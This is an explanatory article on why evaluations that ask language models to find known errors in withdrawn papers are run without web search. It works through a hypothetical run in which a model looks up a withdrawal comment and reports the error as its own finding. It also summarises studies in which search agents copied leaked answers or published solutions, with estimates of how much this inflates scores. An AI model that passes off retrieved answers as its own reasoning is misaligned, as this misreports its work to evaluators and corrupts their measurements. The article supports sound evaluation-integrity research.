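# Why tests of language models' reasoning about a document are run without web search

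## What an error-finding test measures and why its answers are public

An error-finding test gives a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, a scientific paper with a known mistake and scores the model on whether it finds the mistake. Researchers build these tests partly to learn how well models reason about long technical documents, and partly because journals short of reviewers could use a tool that catches fatal errors. Many of the tests use papers that their authors or publishers have withdrawn or corrected, with the public explanation of what went wrong as the answer key. A model with web search could look up that explanation instead of finding the mistake itself, so evaluators often turn search off.

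Oliynyk posted *Global existence of solutions to the Einstein-Yang-Mills-dilaton equations*, a proof paper in mathematical physics, in August 2002 on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. He revised it a month later and withdrew it in March 2004, but its arXiv page still lists both full versions. An evaluator can give a model one of these versions and ask it to find the error that invalidates the paper. To find the error from the text, the model has to follow the argument as far as section 7 and notice that the proof of one lemma fails. If it has a search tool, it can instead look up the title and find the arXiv page, where the comments and the abstract both say "Paper withdrawn due to an error in the proof of lemma 7.4".

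### Input, output and grading

In an error-finding test, a model is given a paper and a short instruction. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used papers withdrawn from arXiv in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. They asked models for errors that would invalidate a paper's conclusions and told them to ignore typos and any limitation the paper's authors had properly acknowledged. The model returns a list of at most *k* problems (five in their test), each with a description, a location such as an equation or section number, and an explanation.

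Grading means comparing that list with the reference error, which is the known error as an author or editor described it. Specialists in each paper's field could do this by hand, but they are expensive, so Zhang and Abernethy used other language models as judges. They gave the judge one reported problem and the author's withdrawal comment, and asked whether the two described exactly the same problem. The judge was to answer "No" unless it was certain. The hit rate at *k* is the share of papers for which at least one of up to *k* reported problems matches the reference error. For example, a model that reports up to five problems per paper and gets a match on 40 papers out of 100 has a hit rate at 5 of 40%.

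The judge in this comparison sees only two short descriptions, not the paper, and decides whether they agree. A model that copied the withdrawal comment into its answer would therefore be as likely to score a hit as one that had found the error in the proof, and probably more likely, since copied words match better than independent ones.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) graded more strictly. Their test, SPOT, has 83 papers with 91 known errors. A reported error counts only if its location matches the reference error and a model judge then confirms that the descriptions match too. This judge, too, does not assess whether the error is real. Everything else a model reports counts as a false alarm, which is a strong assumption when 76 of the 83 papers have just one listed error. Son and colleagues defend it with case studies of two papers, in which experts checked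 the models' reports of unlisted errors and found one that was right, about a surface area in the wrong unit. Zhang and Abernethy instead asked their judges whether each unlisted problem was genuine, this time with the paper attached.

The answer key can be no more precise than the person who wrote it. Zhang and Abernethy count comments of the "error in Lemma 2" type among the weaknesses of their own test. For example, Oliynyk added that numerical evidence strongly suggests Lemma 7.4 is true, so the fault lies in the proof and perhaps not in the statement. A model that called the lemma false would locate the error correctly but describe it wrongly. A judge with only the one-line comment would have little basis for deciding whether to count that answer as correct.

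### Why evaluators want real mistakes

Evaluators can also insert errors into sound papers, but then they test only for the kinds of mistake they thought of. The errors in withdrawn papers arose in real work, and at least the author missed them at first. Hu and Li (2024) announced a result in number theory in *A form of refined Roth's theorem and its application to the abc-conjecture* and withdrew it within a week. Xu (2020) claimed a complete proof of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomial maps, in *The intrinsic topology of linear maps* and withdrew it after 13 days. Ball and Lavrauw (2017) withdrew *Planar arcs* after almost nine months, and Oliynyk's paper stood for nineteen months. These delays are a poor measure of how hard the errors were to find, since they also depend on how many people read each paper, but a test built from such cases probably covers a wide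 range of difficulty.

The other advantage is that someone in a position to know has confirmed the error. Son and colleagues kept a reported error only if the paper's own authors had accepted it, either by withdrawing the paper or by publicly acknowledging the error. They did not rely on errors that merely looked evident, because many of the papers address open research questions. Without an author's admission, an evaluator has to work out whether the paper or the model's criticism of it is right. Admissions can still mislead, because, as Zhang and Abernethy acknowledge, some authors may have given inaccurate reasons.

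Both groups also excluded errors that no reader could detect from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the authors' code. A model still needs background knowledge to find the remaining errors, but it should not need any other document. A ban on search is therefore reasonable, because in principle it removes nothing the task requires.

### The public records

In mathematics and physics, the main source of papers with known errors is arXiv, where authors who withdraw a paper leave a short comment on its page. *WithdrarXiv* (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) collected these comments for more than 14,000 papers, covering arXiv's whole history up to September 2024, and used a language model to sort them by reason. The largest group, 6,018 papers or about 40%, was withdrawn for factual, methodological or other critical errors. Most of the rest can't be used in an error-finding test, because the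 authors withdrew unfinished work (3,143) or had merged the paper into another publication (2,843).

Error comments vary widely in how much detail they give. Some authors admit only to "some mistakes". Hu and Li wrote "There is an error in Theorem 1.6", which gives the location but doesn't explain the error. Xu named Proposition 3.2 and added that the main theorem fails as a result. One author in the collection of Rao and colleagues gave a complete answer to the test question: the page, the equation, and an explanation that an integral converges in a limit where the paper had claimed otherwise.

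About a third of the error comments are specific enough to grade against. Zhang and Abernethy used a model to pick out the comments that clearly specified the error, and it returned 2,190. Son and colleagues used a different model to select comments that pinpointed a section, figure, equation or table, and they kept 1,855. Comments on papers withdrawn for lack of novelty also often leave out the detail needed for grading. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a project on checking whether mathematical results are new, collected 26 such withdrawals, and only 12 of the comments identified the earlier work. A program can easily retrieve withdrawal comments. In *Beyond Correctness*, one query to arXiv's public interface for withdrawn mathematics papers returned about 2,600 results.

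Later versions of a paper can reveal more about an error than the withdrawal comment does. Ball and Lavrauw withdrew a paper because of an error in "the differentiation argument" and wrote that most of the results still hold, but the others need a stronger hypothesis. They posted a new version six weeks later. By comparing the two versions, a reader can look for the hypothesis that changed and work back to the step that failed.

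Other preprint archives hold similar notes. *Withdrawal of: Solution of the Ovals problem*, on a French archive, identifies the false claim as the assumption, in the proof of Lemma 2.4.1, that an operator is self-adjoint. Four colleagues had pointed out the error. The two-sentence *Retraction Note* (2025) to a report in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a series in theoretical computer science, reports that an anonymous referee found a gap in the proofs of Theorems 6.2 and 6.4, on which every result in the paper depends.

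Journals publish retraction notices to tell readers that they should no longer rely on a paper. According to *Retractions in Arts and Humanities* (2023), a notice should explain in sufficient detail why the findings are unreliable, state whether the cause was honest error or misconduct, and be free to read. Practice falls short of this standard. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024) has a separate category for retractions with an unspecified or unclear reason. The retraction itself is easy to see. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes three retracted articles found by accident in the journals it sampled, all with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. So a search for a retracted paper's title will often turn up the retraction, even when the reason is harder to find.

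An erratum corrects an error in a paper that otherwise stands. Errata tend to be the most explicit of these records, since the author usually has to identify the wrong passage to replace it. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 59 led to errata and 32 to retractions.

PubPeer is a website where readers comment anonymously on published papers. Son and colleagues found 25,378 cases where a comment pointed to a specific place in a paper. Complaints about duplicated images were so common that the researchers had to remove some to keep that type of error from dominating the test. A PubPeer comment is only an allegation until the author replies, but it gives a model that retrieves it the exact location of the suspected error.

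The Retraction Watch database indexes retractions. It opened in October 2018 with more than 18,000 papers and conference items retracted since the 1970s, as Taylor reported in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*. Each entry labels the reason for the retraction. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), for instance, identified error cases by searching the labels for "error", "contamination" and "unreliable". A model could learn from such a label what type of problem to expect, but the lemma or figure at fault is more likely to be in the retraction notice.

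### Search tools and contamination

A language model without tools can draw only on its training and the text it is given. With a search tool, the model can also write a query, which the software around it sends to a search engine. The software adds the results (titles, addresses, a line or two of each page) to the text the model is reading. The model then chooses a result, and the software fetches that page and adds it too. These steps can repeat many times before the model writes its answer. By then, the paper and everything the model has retrieved are in one long text, and the answer may not show which part it came from.

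Search-time contamination happens when a model taking a test retrieves the answer to an item, or material that reveals it. The term comes from *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models with search opened online copies of question sets, with the answers attached, for about 3% of the questions on three general benchmarks. The paper's definition is too narrow for error-finding tests because it covers only clues that derive from the test itself, such as an uploaded copy of the dataset. When a test uses a withdrawn paper, the withdrawal comment existed first and the evaluator made the test from it. Han and colleagues could ask for leaked copies to be removed, but it would not be sensible to ask arXiv to remove a withdrawal comment, because it is there to warn readers.

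The older worry is training contamination, in which the test item or its answer was in the model's training data, so the model may recall it without any tools. The usual precaution is to choose recent papers, and Son and colleagues used only those published from 2024 on. This doesn't stop a model from finding answers through web search, because it may find even a comment posted yesterday.

Training data can also include a paper without its correction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of academic texts for training language models, and estimated that about one in three were there. For 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Commercial developers train on much more than one collection, so the figure does not apply directly to their models. Still, a model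 can see a flawed paper in training without seeing what was wrong with it, whereas a live search for the paper's title can bring up both.

To grade an answer, evaluators need a record that identifies the error, so they can't prevent models from looking up answers simply by choosing papers with less revealing records. They discard comments that mention only "some mistakes" and keep those that name a lemma or an equation. The screening that cut 6,018 arXiv comments to about 2,000 therefore selected the papers whose answers are easiest to look up. Zhang and Abernethy said they gave their models no tools of any kind because a model with web search might find the comments online.

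## How web search turns error-finding into lookup

### One run, step by step

Suppose an evaluator leaves web search on and gives a model Xu's claimed proof of the Jacobian conjecture, asking for up to five errors that invalidate the conclusions. The title is on the first page, and the model has an ordinary reason to search for it, since anyone checking a proof of a well-known conjecture would want to know whether other mathematicians had accepted it. Automated reviewers also search for related work to judge whether a paper is new. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, built a reviewing system with a component for this, but they turned it off for withdrawn papers because it might find the withdrawal comments.

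The model searches for the title, perhaps with the author's name, and the paper's arXiv page probably appears near the top of the results. The extract under it may include the withdrawal comment, and if it doesn't, the model can open the page. Either way, the model now has the author's statement that Proposition 3.2 is wrong.

Hiding the authors' names would not stop a model from looking up a paper, since it could search for the title or a distinctive sentence. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), a study of how models review conference papers, removed names, affiliations, email addresses and links from the PDFs, but still disabled search so that the models could not look up the papers or their authors.

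The model can now reread Proposition 3.2 and only has to explain what is wrong with a step already identified as wrong in the author's comment. This is much easier than the task the evaluator set, which was to check every step and decide which of them, if any, is false. The model can add details from the proof that the comment leaves out, so its answer will partly be the product of careful reading and will look as if it entirely is.

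The model then reports the error as its own finding, and it may not have to hide anything to do so. Zhang and Abernethy's answer format has fields for the problem, its location and an explanation, but none for a source, and they told models there was "No need to provide references". This was harmless in their test because the models had no tools. With search on, the same prompt would give a model no reason to mention the arXiv page. The model can also fill four of the five places in its answer with problems it found by reading and use the fifth for the error from the comment, since one match is enough for a hit.

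Researchers have recorded similar runs on exam-style questions. Han and colleagues show one in which Sonar Deep Research, Perplexity's search agent, calculated an answer, then found a copy of the test with a different answer and gave that one instead. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced a run of Tongyi Deep Research, Alibaba's agent, on a medical question. The agent abandoned its earlier line of reasoning once it found the answer on the study website Chegg. Wang and colleagues also found that when a website lists the answer options in a different order from the test, the agent can pick the wrong option at first and correct itself a turn or two later.

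### Why the grade looks the same

The judge compares the reported problem with the author's comment, so it has to accept the right answer about Proposition 3.2 however the model reached it. Giving the judge the paper would not help, because the judge would only confirm that the error is real.

Counting false alarms, as Son and colleagues do in SPOT, doesn't reveal that a model looked up the error either. A model that has found the correction can report only that error, so it would get more hits and fewer false alarms, as an unusually careful reader would.

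To tell the difference, an evaluator has to see how the model reached its answer, and that record is often missing. According to Wang and colleagues, commercial research agents return a finished summary and a list of web addresses, but not the queries or intermediate steps. The researchers therefore had to compare the pages these agents visited with the questions, then check by hand whether the pages contained the answers.

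Even with a complete log, a grader may be unable to tell whether the model would have found a paper's error without the withdrawal comment it opened before answering. The model might already have listed Proposition 3.2 among three doubtful steps and used the comment to choose among them. Such an answer combines reading and lookup, so it deserves neither full credit nor none.

### How much a correction gives away

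Wang and colleagues sort leaks of exam questions by whether the agent retrieves addresses of pages connected with the test, text with the question but not its answer, or text with both. Only text with both raised accuracy consistently. Corrections need a different scale, because a withdrawal comment often contains only part of the answer. A model may learn only that the authors withdrew the paper, or it may find the location of the error or a full description of what went wrong.

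The damage also depends on the type of answer the test requires. A yes/no test requires a judgement on whether a paper contains a serious error, a localisation test requires the lemma, equation or figure at fault, and a free-text test requires an explanation of the fault.

| What the model finds | Yes/no test | Localisation test | Free-text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare fact of retraction | Gives the answer | Confirms that there is an error to look for | Confirms that there is an error to look for |
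| The location of the error | Gives the answer | Gives the answer | Narrows the search to one passage |
| A full description | Gives the answer | Gives the answer | Gives the answer |

Whether a paper has been retracted is the easiest thing to find. Journals put "RETRACTED:" in front of the titles of retracted papers. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, also exposes retractions in machine-readable records, according to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*. If a yes/no test mixes retracted papers with sound ones, a model can sort them by retraction status without reading them.

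The label helps less in the other two kinds of test, but it still gives the model a reason not to return an empty list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading PDFs without tools, reported no problem in 64.9% of Zhang and Abernethy's test papers, although the authors had withdrawn every one because of an error. A model that cautious might do much better if it were told only that a paper had been withdrawn.

A model can solve a localisation test by finding a comment that gives the error's location. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built such a test from arXiv mathematics papers that their authors had later corrected, and a model scores by naming the right theorem or lemma. The author's note on the new version of one paper mentions "Minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1", which is the complete answer. In a free-text test, the model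 would still have to explain what was wrong, but it could concentrate on a page or two instead of searching the whole paper. Half the papers in Zhang and Abernethy's test set run to 14 pages or more, and the longest has 136.

A free-text test is even easier to pass by lookup when the answer key is vague. Teo and colleagues give the example of a paper withdrawn because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". Their reviewing system had objected that the correctness of Lemma 9 was "not convincingly established, particularly the intricate algorithm", but the model judge did not accept this as an exact match. A model that had looked up the withdrawal comment and reported only a flaw in Lemma 9 would probably have passed, because its answer would have matched the key. Lookup can therefore score higher than reading the paper.

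A lenient judge creates the opposite problem. Zhang and Abernethy describe a paper whose author had admitted to an error in equation 13. A model reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation in that paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, rated it "extremely likely" that this was equation 13. A judge this lenient might also accept a made-up error, as long as the model placed it at the location given in the comment.

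A model that finds a full description of the error has almost nothing left to do. In a comment on another paper in the test by Barkallah and colleagues, the author explains that the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong because it places one set inside another that is defined by two equations, but takes only one of them into account. A model could answer any of the three kinds of test correctly by rewording this comment. Asking for a more detailed explanation makes a test harder for a model reading the paper, but not for one that has found a comment like this.

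### Less obvious routes to the answer

Even if an evaluator hid retraction notices and withdrawal comments, a model with search would have several other ways to find the answer.

A model with web search could compare the paper with its corrected version, as a reader can with the two versions of Ball and Lavrauw's paper. This works even if no one has described the error. If the authors repaired only one lemma, the changed passage shows where the error is, and the new wording often shows what was missing. The comparison is less useful when the authors rewrote the whole paper, because the correction is then one of hundreds of changes. The test by Barkallah and colleagues is exposed in this way because it uses papers whose authors later posted new versions on arXiv. Teo and colleagues warn that the same comparison can reveal a planted error if the correct original is online.

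A model with search can also look up a paper's flaws in public peer reviews. Many machine-learning conferences publish reviews on OpenReview, the website where they handle submissions. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, collected 10,000 submissions to one conference, ICLR 2026, along with 37,993 official reviews. They used the reviews as the answer key to test whether a model could anticipate the reviewers' objections. A model with search could have found those reviews on the same page as the paper. They also withheld the ratings, the authors' replies and the final decision, because these can give objections away. Since authors may have revised the PDF currently on the site in response to the reviews, Parsa and Rezaei looked for earlier versions and recovered them for 3,398 of the 10,000 papers.

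Some journals publish their referees' reports too. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers worked from the pre-review manuscripts, and the researchers blocked the publishers' websites because they carried both the finished articles and the referees' reports.

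The test set itself may be online. Zhang and Abernethy put their dataset on GitHub, a site for sharing code, together with the models' answers and, where available, their reasoning. Barkallah and colleagues posted their tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Publishing a dataset lets others check and reuse the work, but an entry in it can be easier for a model to use than the original notice, because it pairs the paper directly with the known error. Restricting downloads offers limited protection because, as Han and colleagues point out, anyone with access can upload a public copy. The leaked answer in their Sonar example came from such a copy.

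Not every search tool can use this route. When Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, the agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspected that the search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Evaluators can't rely on this limit, because newer tools may not have it.

Research papers about a test can also reveal its answers. Authors usually print a few sample items to show what the test looks like. Barkallah and colleagues, for example, print a table with three papers' titles, their authors' comments and the locations of the errors. A model given one of these papers could find the answer by searching for the paper's title, even if the evaluator had blocked its arXiv page and the dataset. This affects few items per test, but the samples can spread to summaries and blog posts. Han and colleagues list research papers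 that describe dataset examples among the sources that remain available after an evaluator blocks Hugging Face.

### What lookup does to a score

A simple formula shows how these leaks change a hit rate. Let *p* be the model's hit rate from reading alone, *r* the share of papers for which it finds the correction, and *q* its hit rate on a paper once it has found the correction. The measured hit rate with search, *s*, is then

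*s* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *rq*.

The first term covers the papers for which the model finds no correction and has to rely on reading, and the second covers those for which it finds one. In practice *q* is an average over different degrees of leak. It should be close to 1 for papers whose error is fully described online, and not far above *p* where the model finds only that the paper was withdrawn.

OpenAI's o3 achieved a hit rate of 48.2% without tools in Zhang and Abernethy's test (*p* = 0.482). Suppose that search finds the correction for 30% of the papers (*r* = 0.3) and that the hit rate on those papers is 95% (*q* = 0.95). These two values are invented. The measured hit rate would then be 0.7 × 0.482 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 62.2%, which is 14 percentage points higher than without search.

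A second model might be worse at reading but better at searching, with the equally illustrative values *p* = 0.40, *r* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.95. Its measured hit rate is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 73.0%. It scores almost 11 points higher than the first model, although it is 8 points worse at finding errors by reading. With *p* and *q* unchanged, it would score higher than the first model even if it found the corrections for just over 40% of the papers.

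Subtracting *p* from both sides of the formula gives the size of the inflation:

*s* − *p* = *r*(*q* − *p*).

For the same *r* and *q*, a weak reader therefore gains more from search than a strong one, because it misses more errors by reading alone. If all models searched equally well, their ranking would stay the same, but the gaps between them would shrink. With *r* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.95 for both models, the 8.2-point gap in reading would fall to 3.3 points, which random variation could easily hide in a test with a few hundred papers. The ranking can change only if models differ in how often they find corrections or how well they use them. This is likely, since models come with different search tools and use them to different extents.

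The formula assumes that *r* is unrelated to difficulty, meaning that the papers whose corrections the model finds are, on average, as hard to read as the rest. But a model might search more when it is stuck, and so find corrections mainly for papers on which reading would have failed. For example, suppose that the first model's hit rate from reading is 55% on the papers whose corrections it doesn't find and about 32% on the others, which still averages to 48.2%. Its measured score would then be 67.0% instead of 62.2%. On the other hand, authors may write more precise comments about simple errors, such as a wrong sign. The model would then tend to find the answers to items it could have solved anyway, and the inflation would be smaller than the formula predicts.

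The formula also leaves out the legitimate help that search can give. A model might look up a theorem the paper cites and notice that the authors misapplied it. That would raise the hit rate on papers with no correction online, and an evaluator comparing *s* with *p* could not tell this gain from the effect of lookup.

An evaluator who runs the test only with search on observes *s* and nothing else. Solving the formula for the reading ability gives

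*p* = (*s* − *rq*) / (1 − *r*),

which requires both *r* and *q*. Without them, very different models fit the same result. A score of 62.2% could come from a model that reads at 62.2% and never finds a correction. It could also come from one that reads at 20% and finds the correction for 56% of the papers, with *q* = 0.95. If finding a correction never hurts, the score does at least set an upper limit, since *p* cannot then be higher than *s*. It sets no useful lower limit.

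A rough guess at *r* is not enough either. Suppose the second model's score of 73.0% and its *q* of 0.95 are known exactly. The correct *r*, 0.6, gives a reading hit rate of 40%, but a guess of 0.5 gives 51% and a guess of 0.7 gives 22%. Dividing by 1 − *r* magnifies any error in *r*, and the effect grows as a model finds more corrections. With a full search log, an evaluator could count the papers for which the model opened a correction and score the rest separately. But the count would have to include every route to a correction, even a sample table in someone else's paper, and the remaining papers would have to be as difficult as the ones set aside. Turning search off makes *r* zero, so *s* equals *p* whatever *q* is.

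## How much search inflates scores where it has been measured

No published study appears to have tested the same models on the same retracted papers with and without search, so nobody has measured *r* and *q* for this kind of test. Researchers have measured the effect of search on other tests, mostly sets of exam questions. Leaked answers added about half a percentage point to some overall scores. But in one test built from research papers, runs that closely matched the source paper scored about twice as high as the rest.

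### Copies of exams on Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three tests that developers had mostly used for models without search. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The agents answered each GPQA question four times. The researchers logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if the address of any page retrieved for it contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

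On HLE, the three agents retrieved such a page for 3.36%, 3.44% and 3.36% of the questions, or 80 to 86 questions each. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. The check is crude because it misses copies on other websites or under other names, and it counts a page even if the agent didn't use it. Wang and colleagues add that a Hugging Face page may show the questions without the answers.

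The agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the others, by more than 10 percentage points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but Sonar Deep Research gained only 1.3 points. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the contaminated questions and sometimes did worse.

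These comparisons are hard to interpret because the contaminated questions may have been easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, where the first comparison had shown none. The agent may have found copies mainly for questions it would otherwise have got wrong, in which case the leak only raised its accuracy on them to the average.

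A drop of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions changes the score on the whole test by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that even small differences matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 was 2.2 points ahead of o4-mini. Half a point would not have reversed that order, but it could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

The researchers also compared normal search with four restricted settings: no search, search with Hugging Face blocked, search of Hugging Face only, and search limited to pages from before the test's release. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with normal search as with no search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face reduced the agents' gains only slightly. The date limit lowered their scores on both tests, but the scores stayed well above those with no search or with Hugging Face alone. GPQA scores barely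 changed across the settings.

Most of the gain from search therefore did not come from the copies on Hugging Face. Much of it was probably legitimate, especially on SimpleQA, since looking up a fact is a normal way to answer a factual question. Some may have come from leaks that the address check could not detect. The lower scores under the date limit are consistent with such leaks, because the limit should remove later copies and discussions of the questions, but it also removes later pages that are merely informative.

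The experiment gives a rough range for the inflation. The inflation is at least the drop in score when the known copies are blocked, and at most the whole difference between scores with and without search, provided that search does no other harm. For Sonar Deep Research on HLE, this range is wide, from about half a point to about two-thirds of the agent's score.

### Leaked answers in medical exams

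Wang and colleagues examined the contents of pages as well as their addresses to find out what the agents had read. They used 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific tests and ran most of their experiments on Tongyi Deep Research, which provides a full record of its queries, pages and intermediate reasoning.

They detected each of their three types of leak in a different way:

- For benchmark metadata leakage (an address connected with tests), they matched the search results against a list that included Hugging Face, GitHub, flashcard websites, the names of the tests, and words such as "quiz" and "question".
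- For question-context leakage (the question without its answer), they measured the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, as a fraction of the question's length.
- For explicit answer leakage (the question with its answer), they had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge the pages, with instructions to reject questions that were merely similar, such as the same case with a patient of a different age.

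Human checks supported the judge's decisions. About 95% of the explicit leaks it reported on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, were real. On 160 questions from another test, Medbullets, it found 83% of the leaks that human annotators had found, and it reported no false ones.

The table shows how often the agent found an explicit answer and how accurate it was. The percentages for leaked questions combine two subgroups that Wang and colleagues report separately.

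| Test | Questions | Share with a leaked answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% | 73.9% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 100% |
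| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 88.9% |

MedMCQA stands out because its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and circulate widely on exam-preparation websites. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, the leaks added about 5 points by the inflation formula, roughly a third of the agent's gain from search. On MedXpertQA the agent gained 12 points, but it found leaked answers to only 23 of the 2,450 questions and got 17 of those right. Leaks can explain at most 0.7 points of that gain, unless the judge missed many other leaks.

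Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's answer at the step where a leak appeared with its answer one step later. On MedQA, explicit answers appeared 39 times, and the number of correct answers rose from 3 (7.69%) to 35 (89.74%). On MedMCQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% across 769 such events.

These jumps overstate the value of the leaks, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet offered an answer. The agent answered 89% of MedQA correctly without search, so it would probably have got many of the 39 right in the end. Its final accuracy on the leaked MedQA questions is a better guide, and that was only 8 points above its score on the whole test without search.

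The researchers then estimated how quickly the agent reached a correct answer, using a statistical method that usually measures how quickly patients recover or die. They expressed the effect of a leak as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given step, an agent that has not yet answered correctly is twice as likely to do so if the leak has already occurred. For explicit answers, the ratio was 4.2 on MedQA and ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE. The HLE figure is based on only five events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32. The Medbullets interval just includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

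Seeing the question without its answer did not reliably help the agent. It was associated with slower progress towards a correct answer on MedQA and MedMCQA (ratios of 0.64 and 0.72) and had no clear effect on the other four tests. When the agent found the wording of a MedMCQA question but never its answer, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 84% when it saw only suspicious web addresses. The page itself probably did little harm, since an agent is likely to search longer when a question is difficult and so find more copies of it.

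Question-context leakage was still a useful warning, because on four of the tests an agent that had come across the question in its searches was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the explicit answer at each later step.

According to Wang and colleagues, contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. This matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where they detected no leak of any type (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149. Those three account for at most 2 points of the difference, even if the agent would have failed them all without the leaks. The rest could come from leaks the judge missed, or the 77 questions may have been harder.

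### Why many leaks can add little to a score

Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, had the highest leak rate on MedQA, but search barely raised its score. Wang and colleagues gave it the first 100 questions and checked by hand whether the pages it visited contained both the question and the answer. It had visited such a page for 60 of the questions. It answered 99 correctly with search and 97 without.

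Leaks could not have raised this score by much because the agent got only three questions wrong without search. It must already have been able to answer most of the 60 questions correctly. Some of its 97 correct answers may come from training contamination, since MedQA dates from 2020. If an agent with the same leak rate got only half the questions right without search, leaks could raise its score by up to 30 points.

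The leak rate also depends on which pages a search tool can reach. Step Deep Research, from a Chinese developer, visited pages with leaked answers for only 9 of the same 100 questions, and it scored 93% with search and 92% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that its search engine favours Chinese pages and so finds fewer copies of English exams.

Valyu Deep Research, which searches curated professional sources, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions. The researchers then tried it on PubMedQA, a test made from the abstracts of papers in PubMed, a biomedical research database that Valyu can search. The leak rate was 78% according to the main text of their paper, but 65 out of 100 questions according to an appendix. Limiting search to curated sources did not prevent leaks when the test was made from those same sources.

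The number of leaked answers can overstate how much leaks inflate a score. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts online, so they need search to take it, but they can also find the test's answers that way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detection program flagged 11 more cases in which a team of agents had reached an answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those 11 questions, the agents still got eight right. The score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

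Anthropic did not rerun the questions for every model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it marked nine flagged answers wrong, which lowered the single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01% (*System Card*, 2026). This correction is too large if Sonnet could have answered some of those questions without the leak.

### Tests built from past problems

Evaluators make tests from old software bugs as well as from withdrawn papers. Developers keep public records of the bugs they have fixed, so an evaluator can give a model the old code and ask it to fix a bug. The fixed code is usually online, as an author's correction is.

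In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, looked for this kind of lookup in records of its own evaluations. In one of them, SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in open-source software. CAISI had allowed internet access so models could install the programs they needed. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 found a newer version of the code and used it to write a successful answer. CAISI found no such case for the four other models it checked, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

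CAISI also examined 40 tasks from past computer-security competitions, whose solutions participants had often published. It found three cases in which GPT-5 used a published solution and one in which o3 did. None of the older or weaker models succeeded in this way. CAISI had a language model search the records and had people confirm each case, so it may have missed some. It also ran some models more often than others.

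These counts are low, and CAISI describes successful cheating as "relatively rare" on most of its tests. But CAISI had provided internet access for other purposes, and the models had to reach the solutions with general programming tools. A model with a search tool and a paper's title could find the answer much more easily.

Lookup was far more common in a test based on research papers. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 on Frontier Science, a set of research tasks from OpenAI. The models were supposed to derive the answers themselves, but in many runs they found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. The audit flagged 331 of the 494 successful runs (67%), mostly for this reason. The rates for the two models were 65% and 70%.

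A language model flagged runs for copying, and the researchers compared its decisions with their own on 53 runs. It correctly flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the tested model had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the tested model had worked out the answer. The true rate of copying may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

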